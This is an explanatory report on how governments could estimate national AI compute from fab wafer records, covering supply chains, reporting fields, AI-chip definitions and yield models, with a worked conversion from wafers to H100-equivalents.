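# Using Wafer Production Records from Domestic Chip Fabs to Account for AI Compute

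## How AI chips are made and what a compute account counts

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Each one starts as part of a silicon wafer, a thin disc usually 300 millimetres across, in a fabrication plant, or fab. Fabs log every wafer that enters the production line, so a government could require those on its territory to report how many wafers they start, scrap, finish and ship for each chip design. It could then convert wafers into chips and chips into computing power to estimate how much AI compute the country produces and, with more information, how much it holds. This estimate, called a compute account, could inform export policy and the planning of industry and electricity supply. States might one day also use it as the basis for declarations under an international AI agreement.

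### From a design to a data centre

An Nvidia GPU takes the usual route from a chip designer to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia has no fab, so its engineers, many of them in the United States, design the circuit, and Nvidia pays the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make it. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the design work for a cutting-edge AI chip at a year or longer. The engineers work from a kit that describes one manufacturing process at one foundry, and they finish with files that give the chip's physical layout. Moving the design to a different foundry would mean redoing much of that work, which makes it easier to know where to look for the chips.

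A mask maker, often the foundry itself, turns the layout files into photomasks, stencil-like plates whose patterns the fab prints onto the wafer. Each set of masks is specific to one design.

The fab then puts a blank wafer into the production line, which the industry calls a wafer start. Machines deposit a layer of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, expose it to ultraviolet light through a mask, and etch away whatever the developed coating leaves bare. They repeat this until the transistors are formed, then add the metal wiring that connects them. The process has hundreds of steps, nearly all automated, and takes months for leading-edge chips. TSMC holds the wafer throughout, usually in Taiwan.

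A finished wafer holds dozens of copies of a large AI chip, each a rectangle of circuitry called a die. TSMC or a contractor tests the dies electrically and saws the wafer apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that this takes one to four weeks. From about this point, the company that owns a die may not be the one that holds it. Epoch AI counts a die as Nvidia's inventory once Nvidia receives it from TSMC, but the die usually goes next to another TSMC building.

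The finished wafer then goes through advanced packaging, which joins one or more compute dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory, on a shared silicon base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the HBM and ship it to TSMC. Packaging, assembly and final test, which includes testing at extreme temperatures and voltages, take about eight weeks, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI assumes ten weeks from finished wafer to sale, with a range of eight to fourteen. A good deal of compute is therefore always in production or waiting to be sold. In January 2026 Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of work in process and the same amount in finished goods, most of it probably for AI.

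Other firms, such as Dell and Supermicro, build most of the servers that contain Nvidia's accelerators, commonly in Taiwan or Mexico. A cloud company or AI developer buys the servers and installs them, sometimes after waiting for a building or for power. A tally on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, based on customs and domestic production data, places 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

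Other accelerators take somewhat different routes. Google designs the TPU, but Broadcom, another chip designer, handles the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the chips to Google, according to Epoch AI's notes on its sales estimates. TSMC's customer may therefore not be the company that will use the chip. Huawei's Ascend chips made up about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, by the figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. They are made in a separate manufacturing chain that Huawei turned to after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

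For a compute account, an onshore fab is a plant that makes chips inside the territory of the government that wants the records, whoever owns it. TSMC's Arizona plant is onshore for the United States, but the Taiwanese plants that make most of Nvidia's chips are not, even though Nvidia is an American company. A country's territory and the companies headquartered there can have very different roles in the AI supply chain. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain and Swiss territory to one. Vietnam's territory hosts four positions, while its own firms hold one. They caution that neither kind of link establishes government control. Territory is probably the more useful basis for a reporting duty, because a government can license, inspect and fine even a foreign-owned plant within its borders.

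### Stocks, flows and the unit of account

A country's compute stock is all the AI compute that exists there on a given date. The flow is what a period adds to it. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements

Fab records bear on domestic production, and only loosely on the rest of the line.

Fab records collected from now on cannot recover the opening stock, but it matters less each year because the flow of new chips is growing so fast. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate held, chips more than *n* years old would account for 1/2.5ⁿ of all the compute ever sold, which is 40 per cent at one year, 16 per cent at two and about 6 per cent at three. If a government began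 collecting records today and its country's fabs grew at the world rate, the records would cover about 94 per cent of the fabs' cumulative output within three years. Slower growth would make this take longer.

The world's stock of AI compute has grown even faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), partly because sales surged in 2023 from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the compute in existence at the end of that year was less than a year old.

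Chips differ too much for a plain count of them to mean much. The common remedy is the H100-equivalent, named after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 manages about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so

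1,000,000 TPUv7 chips × 2.3 = 2,300,000 H100-equivalents

Converting chip counts into compute can change the measured growth rate, even from one quarter to the next. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 per cent in units, to roughly 800,000 chips, but doubled in compute, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix had shifted to faster chips (Josh You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

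Peak speed comes from a chip's specification sheet and does not reflect how fast the chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same compute die and peak speed as the H100, but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Memory accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), but the H100-equivalent does not count it.

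*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that does count memory and communication between chips, which gives an idea of the size of the error. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, so each H100-equivalent was doing about 1.8 times as much of that work as a year before. An account in H100-equivalents would have missed this improvement, and any account built on logic wafers alone would have missed much of it, because the memory is joined to the die only after the wafer has left the fab.

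### Why count at the fab

Very few plants can make these chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for leading-edge logic (processes of 5 nanometres and below), with a range of 85 to 95 per cent. TSMC's CoWoS lines also package virtually all high-end accelerators, and the three memory makers supply nearly all the HBM. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading-edge fabs depend on. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that this concentration makes monitoring production feasible. They also judge that nobody could currently build a covert fab capable of making frontier AI chips, because the plant would have to be too large and complex.

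The other advantage of counting wafers is that fabs already do it. A fab has to track each wafer's location and design as an automated line carries it through hundreds of steps, so the company could meet a reporting requirement by sharing part of a log it already keeps.

Every alternative involves substantial inference. Epoch AI's sales figures are based largely on company revenue and estimated prices, and most of its 90 per cent intervals span about a factor of two. Outsiders could check the method when Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch's estimate was 2.54 million, about 15 per cent too low. (Nvidia's chief executive gave the number as 6 million because he counted the two dies in each package separately.) That is a respectable result for an estimate based on earnings calls, but a treaty limit or an export quota would need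 more reliable figures.

Counting chips further down the supply chain is harder. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer covers 86 sites, which hold only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Trade statistics also conflict. China reports 75 times more server value coming from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. China records where goods originate and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's data as an import from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's data as an export to China.

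Still, leading-edge fabs mostly make chips other than AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, took only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Chips for smartphones, PCs and networking equipment are made on the same lines. By contrast, the same four firms took 80 to 85 per cent of CoWoS packaging once TSMC had expanded it, and another Epoch AI analysis puts their share of both packaging and HBM above 90 per cent for 2025. Inspectors could therefore learn almost nothing about AI from a total wafer count, and the reports would have to name the design on each wafer. AI's share of the wafers should rise as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, but not by enough to make naming the designs unnecessary.

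Given these figures, packaging lines may well be the better place to count for a government that has them onshore. But the fab comes earlier in the chain, and every compute die has to pass through one, wherever it is packaged afterwards.

### What governments would use the figure for

Export policy is the most immediate reason to count AI chips from fab records. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. The total is very uncertain, with Epoch AI's range through 2025 running from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Nanos and colleagues report that far more GPUs leave the producing countries than turn up in data centres outside China. A reliable production figure would settle one side of that comparison,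 but it would not show where the missing chips went. The fab records for these chips are also mostly in Taiwan, where the American agencies most interested in them have no direct access.

Grid planners could use wafer starts as early notice of electricity demand, provided the chips stay in the country. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a wafer that enters the line today may take half a year to become a working accelerator. Governments seem to give this part of the supply chain little attention at present. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy and regulatory documents and found that policies tend to name end products such as large language models but omit the materials, design and packaging they depend on.

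Using wafer production records for treaty declarations is a more distant prospect. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, and three include fab inspections.

As of December 2026, no government has announced that it collects fab records to count AI compute. The closest measure is a US export-control rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It took effect on 19 November and directly affects foundries and packagers, which already had to presume that certain advanced logic chips belonged to a controlled class unless they could show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule leaves them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is not approved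 or authorised. The rule also attaches a reporting condition to some exports to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It aims to keep chips and computing power from particular customers and does not set up a national tally of compute.

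## What a fab records about each wafer and what a report would contain

A fab logs its wafers in its manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that routes them through the line. Engineers use the log to find which machine, recipe or mask spoiled a batch. It therefore contains far more detail than a government could use, and writing a reporting rule mostly means choosing what to leave out.

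### Following a wafer through the log

Wafers move through the fab in lots, often of 25, but each wafer also has its own identifier. The T7 standard from SEMI (2016), the chip industry's trade and standards association, defines a machine-readable code of laser-made dots for the back of a 300-millimetre wafer. M12, from SEMI (2023), covers serial numbers in ordinary letters and digits. E90, from SEMI (2025), specifies how each machine tracks the wafers inside it and sends that information to the factory's central system. SEMI's *Line Item Revision to E90-1224* describes E90 as widely adopted in 300-millimetre fabs.

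*Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor Front-End Manufacturing* (Cortez, 2024) describes what a fab's central manufacturing execution system (MES) should track. For each lot, the MES records the product, the revision of the process route and the wafers in the carrier. At each step, it adds the recipe version, the settings and the mask. The guide comes from Critical Manufacturing, which sells MES software, so older fabs may well record less.

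The product identifier ties a wafer to one chip design. The MES links each design's set of masks to the product, checks that the machine has the right mask for the layer and logs the mask's use. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E109* describes a standard under which lithography machines can track masks much as they track wafers. The record of mask use is probably the most valuable part of the log for a compute account, because the masks determine which circuit ends up on the wafer, whatever name appears on the order.

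Fabs do not always process the wafers in a lot the same way or keep them together. Cortez describes an experiment within a single lot of 25 wafers. Engineers print the first layer of six wafers with a different mask, process ten others under a different recipe, and later move some wafers permanently onto another route. The lot's product code may therefore not describe every wafer in it. A report by lot would need to include the parent lot's number whenever a lot splits, or the same wafers could appear twice.

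The fab scraps a wafer that it has damaged or processed wrongly. Sometimes it can rework the wafer instead, by undoing the faulty step and repeating it. A reworked wafer goes through part of the line twice but still counts as one wafer start.

At the end of the line, the fab measures a test pattern on the wafer to check that the process ran correctly. A wafer that passes is a "wafer out". The chips get their first electrical test at the next stage, wafer probe, which produces a map showing which dies passed. SEMI's E142 standard (2024) defines the data in such a map. A tutorial from Critical Manufacturing builds one for a wafer with 520 dies, with fields for the wafer, the lot and the layout, and a bin code for each die's test result.

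SEMI publishes standards for labeling wafer boxes and sending test results electronically when wafers are shipped. The recipient's name and address are more likely to be in the company's order system than in the MES, so a report that includes them would have to combine data from both.

### The three yields and who knows them

Line yield is the share of started wafers that finish processing, which the fab knows from its own log. Die yield is the share of dies on a finished wafer that pass the electrical test, and whoever runs the test knows it first. Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after the dies and memory are assembled, which the packager or final tester knows.

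Even for line yield, a reporting rule would have to specify where the production line ends. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) describes a survey of fabs belonging to five companies in which line yield included losses through the end of die testing, so a wafer broken in the test area counted against it. Other fabs might stop counting when wafers leave the fab.

Die yield affects the final count much more, and the fab's own checks are a poor substitute for measuring it. Leachman explains that inspectors usually check only a sample of wafers during processing and leave out the dies near the edge, where the deposited films are often uneven. Losses there show up only at probe. In one of his worked examples, covering 755 wafers, an average of 43.1 per cent of the dies passed. Counting every die as a good chip would have overstated output by a factor of 2.3.

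It is normal for foundries to ship whole wafers and leave the testing to someone else, though they do not seem to publish how often they do this. According to IAPS, finished wafers typically go to a different facility for testing and packaging, often one owned by a specialist contractor. Foundries then have no particular need to see the test results, although customers may share them to help improve the process.

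AI accelerators are a partial exception. NVIDIA uses contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron to assemble, test and package its final products, according to the *Business* chapter of its fiscal 2026 annual report. But whoever runs the CoWoS line also needs to know which dies are good, because a bad one would waste the expensive memory packaged beside it. TSMC therefore probably holds die test results for most high-end accelerators.

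TSMC's American fabs may not hold the die results for the wafers they make. The Arizona plant belongs to a separate subsidiary, and in 2025 TSMC was still planning its two advanced packaging facilities in the United States. If Arizona's wafers go to Taiwan for packaging, their die results may well be in Taiwan too. The American government could require the subsidiary to obtain them from its parent, but the government would then depend on records made outside its territory.

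Packaging records are even more scattered. UTAC's *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Semiconductors* (2023) describes how one packaging contractor links each die's position on the wafer to its position in the package and stores the link on its own servers. E142 is a common format for these records, but Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* reports that thin profit margins have made contractors reluctant to adopt it, though this is starting to change.

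Records from different companies may also not match. The coordinates in wafer-test data depend on the test machine and its settings, and Sun (2026), in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142*, warns that they probably do not match the coordinates in the E142 map. SEMI planned to vote in the autumn of 2026 on a way to translate between them. The mismatch matters for tracing a single chip back to its wafer, but much less for a compute account, which needs only the number of good dies per design.

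A reporting rule could deal with most of this by requiring the fab to report the number of good dies or, if it doesn't have that number, to name the company that does. The government could then ask that company, whether it is the packager or the chip designer.

### The capacity figures already on sale

Without fab records, analysts usually fall back on capacity. OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's fabs, uses the standard measure, wafer starts per month in 8-inch equivalents. The name is misleading, because it refers to the maximum number of wafers a fab could process in a month and not to the number it actually starts. The 8-inch equivalent adjusts for wafer size. A 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafer has (12/8)² = 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so

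20,000 12-inch wafers a month × 2.25 = 45,000 8-inch equivalents

The OECD states that the measure does not depend on the type of chip, the yield or the die size. It is therefore suitable for comparing investment in factories, but it leaves out almost everything needed to account for AI compute. Of two fabs with the same capacity, one could be making AI accelerators and the other phone chips, and one of them could be half idle.

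The underlying data are also rough. The OECD's database covers 1,433 fabs, 145 of which are research or pilot lines, and draws mainly on two commercial suppliers, SEMI and TechInsights. SEMI's *World Fab Watch* (2026) lists more than 1,600 sites and relies on public filings, investor presentations and what SEMI calls "best-educated estimates". The OECD considers confidence intervals meaningless for such data because the figures reflect informed assumptions rather than observations.

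The gaps would hurt an AI account most in leading-edge production. Samsung's website lists foundry processes at 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 nanometres, among others. When the OECD compared the sources, SEMI's database listed Samsung as producing logic at 3 and 8 nanometres but not at 4, 5 or 7, while TechInsights listed 3 and 5. SEMI gives only one process size per fab, often the most advanced, so analysts who use its data tend to overestimate leading-edge capacity. Estimates for China are probably too low, because Chinese chipmakers have little incentive to disclose their capacity. The OECD thinks the true total is higher than its own estimate.

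Even a very simple mandatory report would improve on this, because it would replace estimated capacity with wafers that the fab had actually counted.

### Three levels of report

A government could ask for wafer records at three levels of detail.

| Level | Fields | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Site totals by process node | Fab and owner; period; process node; wafer diameter; wafers started, scrapped, finished and shipped; wafers in the line at the start and end of the period; test wafers | Measure how busy the fab is and set a ceiling on its AI output |
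| Totals by product identifier | The same wafer counts for each product; chip designer and paying customer; mask-set number; die area; dies per wafer; AI-chip class; good dies, or the holder of the test results | Estimate chips and compute for each design |
| Lot records with ship-to party | Lot and parent-lot numbers; wafer identity marks; product identifier; route; start, finish and shipping dates; scrap and rework entries with reasons; wafers in each shipment; recipient's name and address; test map, if the fab has it | Follow wafers to the packager and audit the totals |

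Site totals are the easiest to collect and the least sensitive, partly because companies already publish something similar. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows that in 2025 its 3-nanometre processes brought in 24 per cent of wafer revenue and its 5-nanometre family brought in 36 per cent. These are shares of worldwide revenue, but a government would want the number of wafers made at a single site.

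Site totals might be enough for a country whose fabs make only older chips, since they would show that the fabs could not be producing competitive accelerators. For a country with a leading-edge fab, they would give only a loose upper limit on AI chip output. AI chips took roughly 11 per cent of leading-edge wafers worldwide in 2024 and 2025. If they took the same share of a fab's wafers, counting every wafer as an AI wafer would overstate the fab's AI output by a factor of about nine.

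To support a compute account, a fab's report would need to give at least a total for each product identifier. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, but only a small fraction of those products can have been AI chips, and a fab could report the rest as a single total. Chip designers would need to give the government a table linking each identifier to a finished chip, its peak speed and the number of compute dies in each package. The report should also name both the designer and the paying customer, since these can differ, as they do for Google's TPU.

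A wafer count would still not show some differences between chips. For example, it could not separate the H100 from the H200, because they share a compute die. This would not be a problem for an account in H100-equivalents, but it would matter for one that tried to include memory.

Lot records would let a government follow particular wafers out of the fab. Huntley, in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain*, distinguishes between tracing a product inside one factory and tracing it between companies, and explains that E142 can link what a company ships to what it received from its suppliers. In principle, officials could therefore match a fab's shipments against a packager's receipts. But the listed recipient will usually be a packaging plant rather than the company that ends up using the chips, and the customer's name on the order may be false, which auditors would have to deal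 with.

The volume of data would be manageable. TSMC's plants can process more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers a year, or about 680,000 lots of 25, and any country other than Taiwan would receive records for only a small share of those lots. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because lot records would show who buys what and when, and how well the fab's process is working. It may be better for fabs to submit quarterly totals by product and keep the lot records on site, where inspectors could ask to see a sample of them.

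### Deciding which products count as AI chips

The last two levels depend on a definition of an AI chip, and foundries' own business categories are much too broad to provide one. TSMC earned 58 per cent of its revenue in 2025 from what it calls high-performance computing, which covers AI accelerators but also PC processors, gaming GPUs, server processors and networking chips.

Performance is the most direct test. American export controls on chips for China already use several measures of it, which NVIDIA lists as total processing performance, "performance density", interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. A compute account would mainly need total processing performance, since it is close to the peak speed used to calculate H100-equivalents. The designer would have to declare this figure, because the fab prints the circuit but the designer sets the clock speed and can switch off parts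 of the die.

Fabs know the die area exactly and can estimate the transistor count from the area and the process. Both would work as a first screen, but they would also flag large server and laptop processors. A limit on each die would be easy to evade, because designers can divide a large chip into smaller dies and join them in the package. They already have good commercial reasons to do this, since smaller dies have higher yields. TSMC makes packages 3.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. It expected to qualify a version 5.5 times that area in 2026 and is developing one 9.5 times that area. Any threshold for area or transistors should therefore apply to the combined total for all the compute dies in a package.

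A fourth possible test is the memory interface. A die that connects to HBM needs special circuitry, which is visible in its layout. Most leading accelerators have this circuitry, and gaming chips generally do not. But the test would miss Nvidia's L4, L40 and L40S, which are data-centre chips with ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia listed all three among the products that came under American licensing requirements in October 2023.

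A combination of tests might work, though no single test is good enough. A rule could presume that a design is an AI chip if it exceeds a set transistor count or has an HBM interface, and let the designer rebut the presumption by showing that the chip's performance is below a threshold. American export controls already apply a similar presumption to foundries. The transistor threshold would have to be low enough to catch chips like the L40S, which would mean some extra paperwork for designers of large laptop processors.

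Some wafers go into AI hardware but should not count towards compute. The silicon base that joins the dies in some CoWoS packages is cut from a wafer too. AI servers also contain networking chips and ordinary processors, such as the 36 Grace CPUs that Nvidia installs alongside the 72 Blackwell GPUs in its rack-sized system. The simplest solution is to put these products in a separate class and leave them out of the total.

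### Test wafers, experiments and gaming chips

Fabs also run wafers that never become products. Cortez describes dummy, monitor, control and "season" wafers, which engineers use to check that a machine is ready for production. The fab measures them afterwards and may reuse, recycle or reclaim them, so one wafer can enter the machines many times. Counting each entry as a wafer start would inflate the total. Test wafers belong on a separate line of the report, where an auditor could still use them to compare how many blank wafers the fab bought with how many it used.

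Engineering lots are harder to account for, because their wafers can contain working chips. An experiment may change one recipe on only a few wafers of an otherwise normal lot. A send-ahead wafer, which goes through a risky step before the rest of its lot as a check, may also be good. Early lots of a new design might be for evaluation only, or the customer might sell the dies that work. If a rule exempted all lots labelled "engineering", companies would have a reason to overuse the label. It would be safer to count any engineering wafer printed with an AI chip's masks, flag it as engineering, and subtract it only when the fab records it as scrap.

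A small exemption for research would probably do little harm. TSMC, for example, runs a programme that gives universities access to its manufacturing, and extended it to 7-nanometre technology in 2025. University research projects like these use few wafers, and their designs are unlikely to exceed a sensible performance threshold.

Designs that Nvidia sells for both gaming and AI are the hardest to classify. Nvidia states that a single architecture serves its different markets. The October 2023 licensing requirements covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, as well as the H100. The RTX 4090 uses the same compute die as the L40S, a data-centre card. The fab makes that die from one design and one set of masks, and the die becomes a gaming or data-centre product only later.

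These wafers yield chips for both gaming PCs and data centres, so counting all or none of them as AI compute would make the national total too high or too low. A separate dual-use class would avoid both errors. The account could then give a range, from counting none of the dual-use dies to counting all of them. The designer's sales figures could narrow that range, but not to a single number, because buyers can put gaming cards into AI servers after the sale.

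## Turning wafer counts into chips and compute

It takes only a few multiplications to turn wafers into accelerators. Epoch AI does the sum in reverse, because it starts from estimates of chip sales and wants to know how many wafers the chips used up:

logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Epoch AI adjusts the dies-per-wafer figure for accelerators that contain more than one compute die. A government with fab records would start from the wafers, so it would turn the formula round. It is clearer to show the number of dies per accelerator separately:

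accelerators = finished wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ compute dies per accelerator

If the fab reports only wafer starts, the government has to multiply by line yield as well.

### A worked example

Suppose a fab reports 10,000 finished wafers, all carrying the same 800 mm² die, and each accelerator contains two of these dies. Nvidia's B200 has two compute dies of about this size, according to Epoch AI's *B200 cost breakdown*.

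The first step is to work out how many dies fit on a wafer. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too high a number, because the round edge cuts through some of the rectangles. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use a common approximation that corrects for this:

dies per wafer ≈ π(D/2)²/A − πD/√(2A)

Here D is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second estimates how many dies are lost at the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an 800 mm² die, this gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8. But the outermost rim of a wafer is unusable, and Epoch AI assumes this rim is 3 millimetres wide. With a usable diameter of 294 millimetres, the formula gives 84.9 − 23.1 = 61.8, or about 62 dies.

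The rest of the example assumes that 65 per cent of the dies pass their electrical test and that 95 per cent of the packages work:

10,000 wafers × 62 = 620,000 dies

620,000 dies × 0.65 = 403,000 good dies

403,000 good dies ÷ 2 = 201,500 packages

201,500 packages × 0.95 ≈ 191,000 accelerators

That is about 19 accelerators per wafer.

This calculation assumes that dies are tested before packaging, so that only good ones go in. That is normal practice for chips made of several dies, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures*. If the packager joined untested dies, the chance that both dies in a package were good would be 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 per cent, and the same 10,000 wafers would yield only about 124,000 accelerators. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips made of several dies,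 multiplies the yields of successive steps for a conventional chip but warns that this doesn't work for multi-chip systems, because their production is more complex.

Packaging yield depends heavily on the number of parts joined. Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, assume that each part has a 99 per cent chance of being attached successfully. Their baseline GPU has twelve parts on its silicon base (four stacks of logic and eight of memory), so its assembly yield is 0.99¹², or 88.6 per cent. Doubling the number of parts lowers the yield to 78.6 per cent. TSMC has reported higher yields. A company speaker quoted in New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* (2026) put them above 98 per cent for a version of CoWoS 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print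 at once. The 95 per cent in the example is therefore probably a little low for a mature packaging line and too high for a new one.

### Estimating die yield without test results

A government that could not get the die test results would have to estimate the yield from the defect density (D₀), the average number of defects per square centimetre of wafer. Multiplying D₀ by the die's area gives λ, the average number of defects per die. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die has a λ of 0.8.

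The simplest model, the Poisson model, assumes that defects land independently of one another and equally often everywhere. The share of dies with no defects is then

yield = e^(−λ)

Real defects tend to cluster. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, models how the density of faults varies between regions of a wafer and between wafers in a batch. For a given number of defects, clustering raises yield, because several defects on one die ruin only that die.

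Murphy's model allows for this variation by averaging the Poisson formula over a range of defect densities, with densities near the average the most likely:

yield = ((1 − e^(−λ)) / λ)²

The negative binomial model adds a clustering parameter, α, that the user can adjust:

yield = (1 + λ/α)^(−α)

A small α means that a few dies have most of the defects. As α grows, the result approaches the Poisson model. Du and colleagues use values between 2 and 5 for a 28-nanometre process.

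For an 800 mm² die, the three models give the following yields, with α set to 3:

| Defects per cm² | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| 0.10 | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| 0.15 | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 6% | 8% |

The choice of yield model makes a difference of only a few percentage points. Defect density matters far more, and outsiders disagree on it. Watson and colleagues at the research institute imec assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi et al., 2026) uses 0.15 as an illustration, which gives a large accelerator die about one defect on average. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, uses 0.5 for most of its work on 3-nanometre chips. At that density, an 800 mm² die could hardly be profitable. The assumption is less drastic for the 88 mm² dies that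 came out best in *CATCH*'s 3-nanometre comparison, which would have a Poisson yield of 64 per cent.

Foundries publish little data on defect density. TSMC once disclosed a defect density of 0.09 for its 7-nanometre process, three quarters after high-volume production began, according to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*. More often it compares a new process with older ones at the same stage of development. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that the 2-nanometre process had fewer defects than its three predecessors had at that stage. Such comparisons help customers choose a process, but a government cannot put them into a formula. They also show that defect density changes as a process matures, so an estimate for one quarter may be wrong for the next.

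In all three models, the 65 per cent yield in the worked example requires a defect density between 0.05 and 0.06. That is well below the figure TSMC gave for its 7-nanometre process. A mature process may achieve it, but the share of usable dies can also be this high for another reason.

### Selling dies with faulty parts switched off

The yield models count a die as good only if it has no defects. But a large GPU consists mostly of copies of the same few circuits, and its designer can switch off a faulty copy and still sell the chip. Kuruppu and colleagues describe this practice, which engineers call floorsweeping. The die in Nvidia's H100 has 144 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, but the main version of the H100 uses only 132. The other 12 may be faulty, or Nvidia may have disabled working units so that every chip of that version has the same number.

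A rough calculation shows how much this can help. The units come in pairs, so the die has 72 pairs and the product needs 66. *Theseus* (2024), a study of chips the size of a whole wafer, uses the standard formula for a die with spare parts. If a die has N parts, needs k of them, and each part works with probability y, then

yield = Σ (from i = k to N) of C(N, i) × yⁱ × (1 − y)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of N. The formula adds up the chances that exactly 66 pairs work, exactly 67 work, and so on up to 72.

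Suppose, for illustration, that the pairs take up two-thirds of an 800 mm² die and that a defect anywhere else ruins it. At 0.15 defects per square centimetre, the average die has 1.2 defects, 0.8 in the pairs and 0.4 elsewhere. Each pair then works with a probability of about 98.9 per cent, and the chance that at least 66 of the 72 work is above 99.99 per cent. Almost all failures therefore come from defects in the remaining third, and 67 per cent of dies, or e^(−0.4), have none there. The plain Poisson model gave a yield of 30 per cent for the same die, so switching off faulty pairs more than doubles the usable yield.

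The real gain could be smaller, because every H100 must present a similar arrangement of units to software. Kuruppu and colleagues explain that the surviving units must fit a common layout, which some dies with few faults might not do. The gain could also be larger, because designers can build spares into other parts of the chip, such as the wiring that connects the cores. Liu and colleagues include spare cores and spare routing in their model, and note that spares add area and power, which limits how many are worth adding.

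What counts as a "good die" depends on the product. A die with too many faults to be an H100 may still be good enough for a slower model, so the same test results could give two different yields. The company reporting the yield should therefore give the number of dies that qualified for each finished product. The government should also calculate compute from the speed of the finished product rather than the complete design. For the H100, counting all 144 units in the complete design would overstate the compute by 9 per cent at the same clock speed.

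Epoch AI uses yield ranges based on public reports rather than yield models. For dies on advanced processes, its general range is 50 to 85 per cent, with larger dies nearer the bottom. For the B200, it uses 40 to 70 per cent, with 60 per cent as the most likely value.

### Which input causes the most error

The 10,000 wafers in the example would give about 147,000 accelerators at a die yield of 50 per cent and about 250,000 at 85 per cent. The total can therefore differ by a factor of 1.7 depending on the die yield, which the fab may not have.

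Multiplying the example's totals by Epoch AI's ratio for Google's TPUv7, about 2.3, converts them into H100-equivalents. The central estimate of 191,000 accelerators becomes about 440,000 H100-equivalents, with 339,000 at the lower die yield and 576,000 at the higher one.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | H100-equivalents | Spread |
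|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 65% | 50–85% | 339,000–576,000 | 237,000 |
| Packaging yield, new process | 95% | 65–95% | 301,000–440,000 | 139,000 |
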